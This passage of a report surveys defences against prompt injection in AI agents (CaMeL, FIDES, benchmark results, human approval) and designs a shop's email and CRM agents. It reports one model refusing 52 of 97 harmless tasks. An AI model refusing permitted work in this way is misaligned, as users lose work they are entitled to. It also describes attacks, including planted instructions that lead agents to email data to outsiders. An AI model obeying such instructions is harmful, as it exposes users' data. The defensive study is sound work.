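The enquiries determine what the summary contains but cannot add a recipient or another tool call. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system based on CaMeL, steps 4 and 5 are CaMeL's main addition to the dual LLM pattern. Without them, planted text could still change the data that goes into a planned call. If the program contains alternatives, such as one reply for complaints and another for orders, untrusted text can also influence which one runs.

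*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, which included making a payment. CaMeL's designers treat this as outside the threats it is meant to stop. The other was a scoring error, because the agent had only quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's words.

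*The LLMbda Calculus* also reran CaMeL. With policies switched off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. These attacks probably targeted the data inside planned calls, which the fixed program does not protect. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the fixed program alone, without policies. In a benchmark where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so better planning seems to reduce it. CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add warnings, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

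CaMeL's protection does not automatically carry over when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL: one reads a database of job applicants, a second coordinates, and a third sends messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent copied the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

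Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Every remaining success had this cause. When the researchers then made agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, no attack succeeded, but task completion in the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES, described by Costa and colleagues, lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes along. Every piece of data carries two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, a summary of both is only for

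{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

A summary of two emails is untrusted if either email is untrusted. A user might ask the agent to check her latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar.

1. The agent fetches the emails. Because they are less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores them in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name.
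2. The planning model has a second model, without tools, read the emails and answer whether they contain a meeting request. FIDES restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planning model reads that answer. If it is yes, it asks the second model to put the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planning model calls the calendar tool with the name of that variable, and FIDES fills in the details.
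5. Before any call with real effects, a separate program checks that trusted data led to the choice of action. For a call that sends data out, it can also check that every recipient may read that data.

The yes or no in step 2 comes from untrusted text, so a strict policy would forbid the calendar entry. A firm can decide to accept a single yes or no from a stranger. An attacker could then put a false meeting in the calendar, but he could also try to do that by asking for a meeting.

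Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the restricted answers. The table gives the number of successes left after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. Task completion is the simple average of the four settings, measured without attacks.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
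| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted data made the checks less disruptive. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. A stronger model narrowed the gap in some settings. With OpenAI's o1, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

The zero result also depends on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a firm has to label its data without knowing where an attacker will write. FIDES also does not guarantee that a summary is true. An email can still make the second model produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends as the user asked.

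### Access, resistance or approval

The argument for restricting access first is that a limit works regardless of what the attacker writes or which model the firm uses. In NetInjectBench, the same written warning reduced unsafe actions to 3.75% with Llama 3.1 but left them at 63.75% with Qwen 2.5. The policy check reduced both to zero. Access limits also contain the damage from an agent's own mistakes.

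Critics reply that a useful agent needs access, and that a firm can only write rules for harms it has foreseen. Agents using CaMeL and FIDES failed many legitimate tasks, and blocking a tool stopped every approved change. These are good reasons to make limits specific, but a firm can still remove access that an agent never uses without blocking any of its work.

Permission rules cannot ensure that an agent's email summary is true. Supporters of more resistant models can point out that a model that ignores planted text protects the summary's content as well as the agent's choice of action. Recent results are encouraging. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes the public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. Fernando Irarrázaval ran it on an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short set of rules against following instructions in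 email. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL.

The email challenge asked people to extract a secret, so it is weak evidence of whether they could have made the assistant send or delete something. Willison thinks training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against relying on it where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn that their benchmark may not contain the strongest attacks. Caution can also make a model less useful. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same benchmark, perhaps because it recognised the setting as a security test. A model's resistance lowers the chance that an attack succeeds but does not limit the damage from a successful one.

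Human approval helps because people know things nobody has written down. A manager may know that a supplier really is changing banks, or that a colleague would never ask for a payment by email. Asking at the right moment can also prevent mistakes, as OpenAI's confirmation policy did in the company's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. But approval is a weak defence if an agent asks about everything, and in the two experiments on approval, groups let through between roughly a quarter and two-thirds of the harmful or unrequested actions they were asked about.

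Data tracking can limit approval requests to the few actions that need them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that asked for approval only when an action failed a policy check made 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer requests than one that asked before every consequential action, and they completed as many tasks. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks data as an agent runs commands on a computer. In 39 of 45 attack runs, its first approval request was for the attack itself. When nobody was available to approve requests, it completed 58.8% of office-style knowledge tasks, down from 88.2%. *APPA* (2026) is designed to avoid some of these failures by working out which further steps would make a blocked action permissible.

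The three approaches can be used together, and the evidence favours applying them in a particular order. A firm should first remove access the agent does not need and set strict rules for the rest. It should then use the most resistant model it can, and reserve human approval for the rare actions that are both serious and hard to judge by rule.

### One agent with email and a CRM

The shop's agent answers customers' emails, updates their records and summarises new enquiries for the sales staff. The agent has to read text from strangers and change records, so the shop cannot make it safe by removing either ability, but the shop can split the work between two agents.

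The first agent summarises enquiries. It has read-only access to new leads and no access to customers' records. It cannot send email or open web pages, and the application displays its summary as plain text, without links or images that could carry data out. Planted text can still make the summary false, so the application shows each visitor's own words beside it. Sales staff lose a little time because they have to copy anything they want to keep into the CRM themselves.

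The second agent deals with customers. Its three tools look up a record, change a delivery address or phone number, and reply to the customer. It has no tools for deleting, merging or exporting records. When a customer signs in, the application gives the agent an access token for her record alone, and the CRM rejects requests for any other customer number. An email's sender address is weak proof of identity, so a customer who asks by email for a change of address receives a link to sign in and confirm it. This is less convenient than having the agent make the change immediately.

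The mail system lets the agent write only to the address already on the customer's record. It sends replies about opening hours or delivery times automatically, up to 60 an hour, and holds anything unusual as a draft. The CRM allows one change of address per customer per day. If the customer also changes their email address, the CRM sends a notice to the old one.

Refunds need a separate tool. The payment system checks that the order exists, that the customer paid for it and that nobody has already refunded it. It automatically pays refunds of up to €50 each, within a daily total of €1,000. An employee decides on larger refunds after seeing the order, the shop's refund rule, the amount and the customer's original message. The agent has no access to suppliers' bank details, because none of its tasks involve paying suppliers.

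Suppose an attacker now writes in the enquiry form that customer 4417 has moved and that the agent should email him the customer list. The summarising agent may repeat this to a salesperson, but it cannot change the record or send the list. If he emails the second agent instead, the CRM rejects the request because he has not signed in as that customer. An attacker who has stolen the customer's password can still redirect her parcels, but not anyone else's.
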